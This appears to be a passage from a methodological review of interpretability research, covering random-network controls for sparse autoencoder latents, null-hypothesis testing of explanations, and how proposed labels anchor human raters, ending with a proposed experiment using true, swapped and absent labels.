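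The difference fits the explanation, but both scores are close to 0. Sentences would also lie close together if the direction really stood for a concept they shared, so the score alone can't separate the two cases. The team argues that a direction whose theme changes from one text collection to the next can't stand for any of those themes. A simple classifier could also identify with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from, using only its activations. The collections therefore occupy different regions of activation space, and one direction picks out a different cluster in each.

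A few unusual sentences are also top sentences for many neurons. Each of the 768 neurons has ten top sentences in the Quora collection, for a total of 7,680, but only 4,551 of these are different. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of the 7,680. Raters who saw these sentences for several neurons would probably give those neurons the same label. The changing themes remained when the team left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers are only part of the explanation.

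BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. The team split each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single collection, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would give almost none. Top-ten lists are a poor way to find such directions because the ten sentences usually have other things in common.

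### Networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies the random-network control to SAEs. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, matched to the mean and variance of the original weights
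- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token appears, so that the input carries no information about the words

The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether the highlighting in new passages marked the right tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random networks overlapped, while the version with meaningless input scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

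The near-chance result suggests that the random networks' scores came from the words in the input. A word such as "papers" always enters these networks as the same vector, and random layers do not erase it. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties that are mostly zero and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE may still be able to recover z. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations the researchers found that random layers kept this sparse structure and could even strengthen it. They leave open whether keeping or strengthening it matters more in transformers.

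The latents themselves were quite different. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(sum over tokens of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on one token. A latent that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random networks it stayed low, and the latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained models had latents that activated on many tokens and still had accurate labels.

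Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring procedure explains part of the result. "Activates on the word *papers*" is about the easiest label to apply, so a random network full of such latents gets a good average score. The paper accepts that SAEs may capture more in trained networks than in random ones, and claims only what the average score can show.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", but couldn't find sensible interpretations for most of the others. For their small model, automated scores did separate the trained network from the random one.

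A label such as "the word *papers*" can also be accurate for a latent in a random network, because the latent does activate on that word. The label describes when the latent is active but gives no evidence about what training taught the network. The BERT themes fail even as descriptions of activity, because "questions about songs" did not describe when neuron 221 was active once the text changed.

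### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The team trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with frozen random encoder weights, with frozen random decoder directions, or with decoder directions that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

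GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 latents from up to 15 top examples, then used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent (half did). In the main result, accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. If scores for single latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 0.03 gap has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.05 with 200 latents on each side. This interval leaves out variation between training runs, because the scores come from a single run.

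The near-match comes from the mildest restriction, which let decoder directions move. It is less surprising than it sounds because the encoder was free to learn, and a label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. The limit on the decoder was also fairly loose, requiring only a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction the SAE has learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

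Korznikov and colleagues argue the opposite, that a direction held this close to a random start has almost no chance of matching a given feature. But their calculation is for reaching a similarity of 0.8 with the feature. It doesn't rule out 0.6, which could already make a latent a useful, if imperfect, match.

The SAE with a frozen encoder is much closer to a random-direction control. Each latent is active when the activations lie far enough along a random direction, and training sets only the threshold and the decoder. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, but the result still shows that some random directions have a theme that a label can capture. The team found themes such as words for kindness among the best-scoring latents from the partly random SAEs, but because these latents were chosen for their scores, they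 don't show how common such themes are.

The scoring test is also rather easy. The 50 passages that did not activate the latent were random, so a broad label such as "sport" would exclude most of them even if the latent responded only to goalkeepers. Using non-activating passages on the same subject would make the test harder and would probably show a larger gap between trained and random directions.

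### What this implies for human raters

Language models wrote the labels and did the scoring in both studies, so neither study measures how people would rate the same latents. A score that cannot separate trained from random networks may reflect the limits of the language model, the labels or the test.

People might be even worse at telling trained networks from random ones if they were only asked whether a latent is interpretable. One latent from a random version of Pythia-6.9B had "Stark" marked in all three of its published examples, in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama labelled it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Most people would notice the shared word within seconds and answer "Yes, interpretable", so a random network full of such latents could get excellent ratings.

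Other questions would probably reveal the difference. Raters who label a random network would produce a long list of single words. A complexity score like the one Marks and colleagues used should also fall sharply for such latents.

The human evidence on random controls is mixed. Random directions did about as well as neurons in BERT, and almost as well as ordinary SAE latents in the medical experts' intruder test. But the researchers who read the latents of the random one-layer model could make little sense of any except those that responded to only one token. They were reading informally and probably knew that the network was random.

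A blind study could mix latents from a trained network and a random one, and ask raters to give each latent a label and a complexity score. If raters accepted 70% of the trained network's latents and 55% of the random network's, the study would need about 160 latents from each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the study also used random directions as a control for SAE pages, raters might recognise them from their weaker examples, because a random direction has a value on every token, while an SAE latent is usually inactive. Setting a threshold so that the direction is active as rarely as a latent would avoid this.

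### Testing against a null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, and test it against an explicit null hypothesis, such as that a random network would have given an equally good explanation. To run this test, researchers apply the same method to B random networks and compute

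p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

In a rating study, the score could be the share of latents that raters accept. Suppose they accept 80% of latents from the trained network and fewer than 80% from each of 20 random networks. Then p = 1/21 = 0.048. If one random network reached 80%, p would be 2/21 = 0.095. With 30 latents per network, the study would need 630 ratings, a lot of work but possible for a small team.

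The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But at every layer, their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

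The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech. According to the paper, much of it is already in the embeddings and survives the random layers. A latent for plural nouns could fail a random-network control in the same way even if its label were correct. That failure would undermine the claim that the network learned to detect plural nouns in this layer, but not the claim that the latent is active on plural nouns.

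The null hypothesis should also depend on the claim being tested. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Comparing against a partly trained network could show when a unit acquired its meaning. Randomly rotating the activations takes less compute because it needs no new network.

There are reasonable objections to requiring null tests everywhere. A researcher who reads top examples to get ideas has not yet made a claim, and the paper exempts exploratory work, along with studies of what people understand from an explanation. Null tests also cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. For example, "politics" and "plural nouns" could both beat every random network on the same four sentences. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and calls removing dead-salmon results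 a low bar.

### After a unit passes

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much evidence a passed null control provides. It starts with a test that scientists often use on simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether a model's variables predict their own future. A model that sets every variable to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems while describing nothing about them. A null control would have exposed this weakness in the test.

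The SAE experiment used a test that does reject the nulls. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They linked each latent to the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the link if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all four kinds of empty latent in all four SAEs, including random directions and latents that were almost never active.

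They then took the 150 latents with the strongest links from each SAE and removed each latent's contribution from the model's activations. If a latent did what its link suggested, the model should have become worse specifically at predicting the linked token. Of the 405 latents they could evaluate, 45% passed this test, with the share ranging from 24% to 58% across the four SAEs. Only 0.5% of control latents passed, although these were active about as often and as strongly.

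The statistical link was therefore informative, since latents with it were far more likely to affect the token. But the ablation did not support more than half of the accepted latents, even though the statistical test had rejected every null. Some of these latents may have had an effect that the ablation missed, so the researchers checked its sensitivity by building directions that should affect a chosen token. The ablation test detected 90% of these in Pythia-160M, where 40% of the real latents passed. If it were equally sensitive to real latents, the true share would be about 0.40 / 0.90 = 44%. The built directions often failed in Pythia-410M, so the results there are harder to interpret. When the researchers instead activated latents where they were normally silent, 65% had the expected effect.

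The 45% does not estimate how many human labels are right, because no human raters took part and the links concerned the next token, while raters usually describe the input. The experiment does show that rejecting a few chosen nulls does not establish what an accepted unit does. A human label that passes a random-direction control would still need a test of its own claim, using new text if the claim is about when the unit is active and an intervention if it is about what the unit does.

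The table sorts the possible errors by whether a proposed theme appears in the examples and whether it belongs to the unit. The lower left cell covers cases like the latent for Italian words such as *nel*, where the English word "the" dominated the published examples.

| | It belongs to the unit | It does not belong to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| The theme is in the examples | Correct label. Predictions on new text can confirm it. | The theme comes from the data or the geometry. Random directions, random networks and a second text collection can detect this. |
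| The theme is not in the examples | The examples hide the unit's meaning. Inputs from outside the sample can reveal it. | The rater invented the theme. Random sets show how often this happens. |

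## Rating after seeing a proposed label

Raters who look for a theme themselves can invent one or find one unrelated to the unit. Many studies instead give raters a label to judge, because a language model can label thousands of latents in the time a person takes to label a few. Seeing a label first can help raters notice a real pattern, but it can also mislead them or simply make them agree with one another.

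### Three procedures

Researchers can collect human judgments about a unit's meaning in three ways:

- *Unaided labelling*: the rater reads the examples and writes a label, or reports that there is no pattern.
- *Labelling, then comparing*: the rater writes a label, then sees a proposed one and may change their mind.
- *Direct judgment*: the rater sees the proposed label together with the examples and decides whether it fits.

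Unaided labelling is the only one of these that measures what people can find on their own, but it misses patterns that are hard to find and easy to check. Few people would work out that a latent responds to base64 strings that decode into ordinary text, but a rater given that description could confirm it in a few minutes. The raters in Marks and colleagues' study who wrote down the topic and missed the grammar might have looked at the marked words if somebody had suggested "plural nouns".

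Direct judgment is fast and uses these easy checks, but it can't show whether the rater would have thought of the same label or whether another label would have seemed just as good.

Having raters write their own label before they rate a proposed one keeps a record of both judgments, but they may favour proposals that sound like their own answer. For *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), some annotators described images in their own words and also rated machine-made explanations, which were lists of concepts. Ratings were slightly higher when an explanation shared more words with the annotator's description. The team saw this as a possible bias towards the annotators' first answers. But accurate descriptions and accurate explanations of the same image also tend to share words, so some correlation would probably exist without any bias.

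*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses two of the procedures to help researchers review machine-written labels for 16,384 latents from the language model Gemma 2 9B. When users judge whether a latent's labels are accurate, they first read its activating examples and form their own idea, then compare it with labels from three language models. In an earlier stage, when users judge whether two latents divide one concept arbitrarily, the tool shows the best-scoring label above each latent's examples as what the team calls an "initial interpretive anchor".

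The team shows the examples first because users who look for the pattern themselves may notice things that the language models missed. The earlier stage loses this advantage by showing a label first.

### Three effects of a proposal

Suppose raters see the four sentences about senators, parties, advisers and voters, with those words marked, and the proposed label "politics". They might approve the label for different reasons.

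*Anchoring* is the influence of an initial suggestion on a later judgment. A rater who has read the proposed label "politics" notices the vote and the budget, and may never think about the grammar of the marked words. If asked for the best label, this rater would sincerely answer "politics".

*Willingness to agree* affects what raters report, even if it doesn't change what they see. A rater who doubts the label "politics", or hasn't read the sentences properly, may still approve it because rejecting it takes more work or because they trust whoever wrote it.

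Even a careful and sceptical rater can make the mistake of *checking only the examples that fit*. Such a rater confirms that all four sentences are about politics but doesn't check whether other political sentences activate the latent.

These effects need different remedies. Asking raters for their own label before showing them the proposed one keeps at least that first answer from being anchored. Making it equally easy to accept and reject a proposal, and warning raters that many proposals are wrong, should make them less willing to agree. None of this would help the careful rater who has only activating examples, because that rater needs political sentences that don't activate the latent.

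### How both labels can look right

Suppose half the raters are shown the label "politics" and the other half "plural nouns". Both labels fit all four sentences, so every rater approves the label they were shown. Agreement within each group is perfect, although the groups have approved different claims about the latent.

Suppose the latent responds to plural nouns and the text collection has 10,000 words. Of these, 400 are plural nouns and 1,000 are in political sentences, with 40 in both groups. The latent is active on every plural noun but on only 4% of the words in political sentences. If the four top examples happen to come from those 40 words, a rater who sees them gives both labels 100%, because all four fit both.

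As with "animal" for the pets unit, a rater can tell from the top examples that the label covers them, but not whether other inputs that fit the label also activate the latent.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. They started with the correct or best available label for each of many units in image and language models, then doubled the number of inputs each label covered by adding random ones. This should lower any useful score, because half of the inputs now have nothing to do with the label. Recall, the score that comes from asking only about the top examples, fell for none of the units. When they instead removed about half of the inputs that each label covered, recall fell for 98.7% of the units. Raters who judge only top examples can therefore catch a label that is too narrow, but not one that is too broad. Correlation, which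 also uses inputs that don't activate the unit, fell for more than 99% of units in both tests.

### Agreement without information

Seeing a proposed verdict can also make raters agree when they have learned nothing about the latents. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the proposed verdict on each latent is "interpretable" or "not interpretable", and two raters both see it. Each rater follows the proposed verdict with probability s and otherwise tosses their own coin.

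Both raters follow the verdict with probability s², and then they always agree. In all other cases at least one of them tosses a coin, so they agree half the time:

Pₒ = s² + (1 − s²) / 2 = (1 + s²) / 2

Each rater says "interpretable" half the time, so expected agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore

κ = ((1 + s²) / 2 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = s²

| Probability of following the verdict | Percent agreement | Kappa | Landis and Koch's word |
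|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.25 | Fair |
| 0.7 | 74.5% | 0.49 | Moderate |
| 0.8 | 82% | 0.64 | Substantial |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 0.81 | Almost perfect |

With s = 0.8, kappa is 0.64, even though the ratings contain no information about the latents and the raters are right half the time. Kappa does not distinguish agreement caused by a shared suggestion from agreement caused by a shared observation.

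If the two raters follow the verdict at different rates, kappa is the product of those rates. For example, rates of 0.9 and 0.3 would give a kappa of only 0.27.

Real raters use their own judgment when they don't follow a proposal. Let κ₀ be the kappa they would reach unaided, and assume they would accept about half of the latents. With random verdicts,

κ = s² + (1 − s)² κ₀

Suppose κ₀ is 0.5. At s = 0.8, kappa rises to 0.66, and nearly all of that 0.66 comes from the random verdicts. At s = 0.5, it falls to 0.375, because one rater often follows the random verdict on a latent where the other doesn't. So raters may have followed the proposals even when kappa is low. In practice, proposals come from a language model that has read the examples, and its verdicts will often match the raters' own. This would usually push kappa up further, and we can't tell from kappa alone how much of the increase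 comes from better judgment.

Researchers can measure s by assigning the verdicts at random. In this model, s equals the rate at which raters say "interpretable" after a favourable verdict minus the rate after an unfavourable one. If raters call 70% of latents interpretable after a favourable verdict and 40% after an unfavourable one, s is 0.3.

### Suggestions that were nearly always right

The best evidence on how suggestions affect raters comes from other annotation tasks. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 social science students sorted German tweets by whether they supported government measures against the pandemic, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally, or were unrelated.

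The team randomly assigned seven students to each of three groups. The first group got no suggested labels. The second got suggestions from a language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The third got the same kind of suggestions in the first round, and in the second round the team kept retraining the model on each student's own answers. Every student labelled 140 new tweets and 60 control tweets for which the experts had agreed on a label.

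| | No suggestions | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that were right on the control tweets | – | 97% | 94% |
| Students' accuracy on the control tweets | 71% | 91% | 83% |
| Fleiss' kappa on the control tweets | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points in one group and 12 in the other. This is good evidence that accurate suggestions can help people with little training. Because accuracy also rose, the extra agreement was meaningful, unlike the extra agreement that random verdicts produce.

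However, the team measured accuracy on 60 control tweets taken from the 200 expert-labelled tweets it had used to develop the model. The model was right only 68% of the time on expert-labelled tweets it had not trained on, so the students probably got much worse suggestions on new tweets than on the control tweets.

Blind copying could also have produced these results. If students in the fixed-model group had copied the suggestion on 77% of control tweets and labeled 71% of the rest correctly, their accuracy would have been 0.77 × 0.97 + 0.23 × 0.71 = 91%. Their kappa would have been roughly 0.8, close to the actual 0.78.

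Other results suggest that the students did not copy that often. They accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, less than the 77% that blind copying would require. If those rates include the control tweets, the students accepted about 65% of suggestions on new tweets and about 90% on control tweets. They also made sensible corrections. The model often labelled a tweet as a neutral comment on government measures because it contained a word such as "measures", and the students changed 99 of these labels to "unrelated", including one on a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit.

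The study provides much less evidence about what happens when a suggestion is wrong. The fixed model's suggestion was wrong for only about two of the 60 control tweets. The new tweets had no verified answers, so the researchers could count the suggestions that students changed but not the wrong ones they accepted.

The fixed-model group's kappa of 0.78 was also well above the 0.54 that the four experts had reached on all 200 tweets. The students probably agreed more because their suggestions all came from the same source, not because they understood the categories better than the people who wrote the guidelines.

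One student was an extreme case of willingness to agree, accepting almost every suggestion and spending less than a second on each tweet on average, while everyone else spent at least seven seconds. The researchers removed the student's answers. They could spot this case from the timing, but they could not have identified a student who read each tweet for ten seconds and then accepted the suggestion out of politeness.

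### A score of 100 as the anchor

Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, used a scored example, rather than a proposed answer, as the anchor. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 77 workers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. Some also saw a standard reply to the same conversation, with a score of 100 on both measures. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens.

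| | Mean rating without anchor | Mean rating with anchor | ICC for readability, without and with | ICC for coherence, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.86 |
| One question per screen | 61.25 | 69.02 | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.15, 0.73 |

The anchor moved the average rating about a third of the way from its unanchored value to 100 when both questions were on one screen, and about a fifth of the way when they were on separate screens. Consistency between raters rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth.

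The reference score may have made ratings more consistent by giving workers a common scale, since when people can use any number, one worker's 50 may mean the same as another's 80. But a reference score of 100 can also lead raters to give similar high scores without reading closely. Workers who saw the reference score spent longer on the task (66 minutes against 55 with both questions on one screen, and 55 against 51 with separate screens), which makes carelessness a less likely explanation, though they also had an extra reply to read.

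The researchers can't tell whether the number or the example reply caused the effect, because every anchored worker saw both. They suggest that the anchor may explain part of the consistency that earlier studies credited to better rating scales.

In feature rating, the equivalent of the score of 100 would be an example page marked "clearly interpretable". The page could teach raters what the scale means, but it could also raise all their scores. A page with a score but no label would affect how strict raters are without suggesting what any particular latent means.

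### When rejecting a suggestion takes work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied why people fail to correct wrong suggestions. In a preregistered experiment, 2,784 online participants checked statements about greenhouse gas emissions, such as a value for a particular year, against tables from company reports. The participants thought an AI system had written the statements, but the researchers had written them and knew which were wrong.

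Everyone saw ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether participants who rejected a suggestion had to enter the right value
- whether the most accurate 10% would get a bonus

Scoring covered the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have been right on three of the seven, or 43%. Average accuracy was 66% when participants only had to reject a wrong value and 68% when they had to replace it.

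People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter a value. They missed more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly balanced, and there was no clear effect on accuracy in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The bonus and the quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference either.

Raters are reluctant to reject suggestions, and the design of a feature study can make this worse. If raters who reject the label "politics" have to write a better one, while those who accept it can move on, more raters will accept it. A fairer design would ask every rater to write a label in their own words, whether or not they accept the proposed one.

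Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI and automation in a survey a week earlier accepted suggestions more readily. They missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics. A lab that recruits raters among AI enthusiasts could therefore get more approvals for machine-written labels than one that recruits elsewhere.

Participants corrected 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors when finding them required applying the rules for counting emissions. A wrong label that fits all the top examples is probably more like this last type of error, because the rater has to understand what the label implies about other inputs.

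Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more accurate without them. Kappa rises when annotators make the same errors, and the researchers warn that agreement may overstate quality when several annotators see the same suggestions. They cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which people's errors were more systematic after seeing suggestions than without them.

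### Which feature studies showed raters a label

Raters in several of the large studies of SAE latents wrote their own explanations without a proposed label. These studies include *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and those by Rajamanoharan and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues.

Raters working together may still get a suggested label from one another. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two researchers jointly inspected 30 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. They saw the top 20 examples, some weaker ones, and the tokens the latent made more or less likely. No machine had proposed a label, but whichever researcher spoke first proposed one to the other. The team expected both false positives and false negatives. A joint rating also doesn't show how often the two would have disagreed if they had rated separately.

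| What raters received | Studies |
|---|---|
| Examples only | Gated SAE study; Rajamanoharan and colleagues; Marks and colleagues; Chiaburu and colleagues |
| Examples only, but two raters worked together | *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Examples first, then proposed labels | Kim and colleagues, when judging whether labels are accurate |
| A proposed interpretation to judge | *From Input to Output*; Danilov and colleagues |
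| A label to apply to new inputs | Bouchacourt and Brison; the Mechanical Turk study |

Researchers studying image networks have long shown raters a proposed label. Oikarinen and colleagues list work by Zhou and colleagues (2015), Bau and colleagues (2017), Oikarinen and Weng (2023) and Bai and colleagues (2025) that asked crowdworkers whether a label described a unit's most activating images, or a very similar question.

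The two researchers in *From Input to Output* both read the language model's interpretation before rating it, so their agreement could partly come from the shared text. Their decisions matched the language model's on 38 and 37 of the 40 latents, but the model had judged the same interpretations, so the match is little evidence about whether another interpretation would have seemed equally convincing.

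The clinicians and the Mechanical Turk workers were supposed to rely on the label, because the researchers wanted to know how well it matched the unit's activity on a mixture of inputs. If the label is wrong, raters who follow it lower its score. Anchoring is much less of a problem when raters use a label to make checkable predictions than when they judge the label itself.

### An experiment with true, swapped and absent labels

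No published experiment on neural units seems to have randomly varied whether raters see a label before they judge. The studies with German tweets and emissions tables make it likely that labels would affect raters, but those tasks had known right answers. Raters of latents often have no such answers, which could make them rely more on suggestions.

An experiment could settle the question by showing raters the same latents with a *true* label, a *swapped* label that describes something else, or no label. To count as true, a label should accurately predict activations on new text, and the researchers should check this before any rater sees it.

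Most swapped labels should be plausible. If a latent for plural nouns gets the label "baking recipes", almost everybody will reject it, and researchers will learn little about how raters handle plausible mistakes. "Politics" is a better swap if the top examples all come from political text, because it fits those examples but fails on new sentences. Researchers could ask a language model for several labels that fit the top examples, and keep one that predicts activations badly. They could also include a few obviously wrong labels to identify raters who aren't reading.

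Here is one version for 12 raters and 60 latents:

1. Divide the latents into three sets of 20 and the raters into three groups of four.
2. Give each group one set with true labels, one with swapped labels and one without labels, and rotate the sets so that each latent appears in all three conditions.
3. Tell the raters that some labels are wrong, but not how many or which.
4. Ask everyone whether the latent is interpretable, and have them write the best label they can.
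5. Ask them to predict which of ten new passages activate the latent, without showing them the activations. On every passage, the true and swapped labels should make opposite predictions.

Each rater sees a latent only once, so nobody can remember an earlier label for it. Each condition gets 240 judgments. This is roughly the smallest useful number, because it takes about 250 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "Yes, interpretable" from 75% without a label to 85% with a swapped one. Ratings from the same person or of the same latent aren't independent, so a larger study would be safer.

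The predictions would provide the clearest results. The table uses invented accuracies for three kinds of rater:

| How raters treat the label | No label | True label | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Check it and use it only if it is right | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Follow it whatever it is | 70% | 90% | 10% |

Swapped labels are needed to distinguish the last two kinds of rater, which would look equally good with only true labels. *Faithful or Fabricated?* shows the same problem with language models as judges. In this 2026 study, researchers gave the models true, flipped or meaningless placebo labels and scored how far their decisions moved towards the label. Under the standard procedure, every model got the maximum score of 1.00 with true labels but about 0 with flipped ones. The team concluded that the models were highly sensitive to labels, but the result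 with flipped labels is more informative about anchoring, because a model that reached the right answer by itself might also appear to follow a true label. Under another procedure, one model came close to 1.00 with flipped labels too.

Researchers should also compare kappa across the conditions. If raters agree with each other more when they see swapped labels than when they see none, but their predictions get worse, the labels have led them to agree on something false.

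Reporting how often raters accept swapped labels would help other researchers interpret approvals. Suppose 70% of the labels in a dictionary are right and raters accept 90% of the right ones. If they also accept 60% of the wrong ones, an approved label has a 78% chance of being right, only slightly above the initial 70%. If they accept 10% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 95%. A study that shows raters only one label per latent, and never a deliberately wrong one, can't distinguish these cases.

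A few additions would separate the three effects. After raters finish a latent without a label, the researchers could show them a true or swapped label and let them revise their answer. This would test labelling and then comparing, and the researchers could count how many people change a wrong answer to a right one and how many do the opposite. To measure willingness to agree, they could tell some raters that a language model wrote the label and others that a student did. They could also add non-activating passages to the page. If raters then reject more swapped labels, many had probably been checking only the examples that fit.

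Some studies show an explanation along with the label, which can make the results hard to interpret. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles after seeing an AI system's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation. The system produced the two versions in separate runs, so the label for an article could also differ between them. The researchers could therefore measure the combined effect of the label and explanation, but not the effect of the explanation alone, and they recommend testing the two separately. To test whether supporting evidence makes raters more trusting, a feature study should keep the label the same and change only the evidence.
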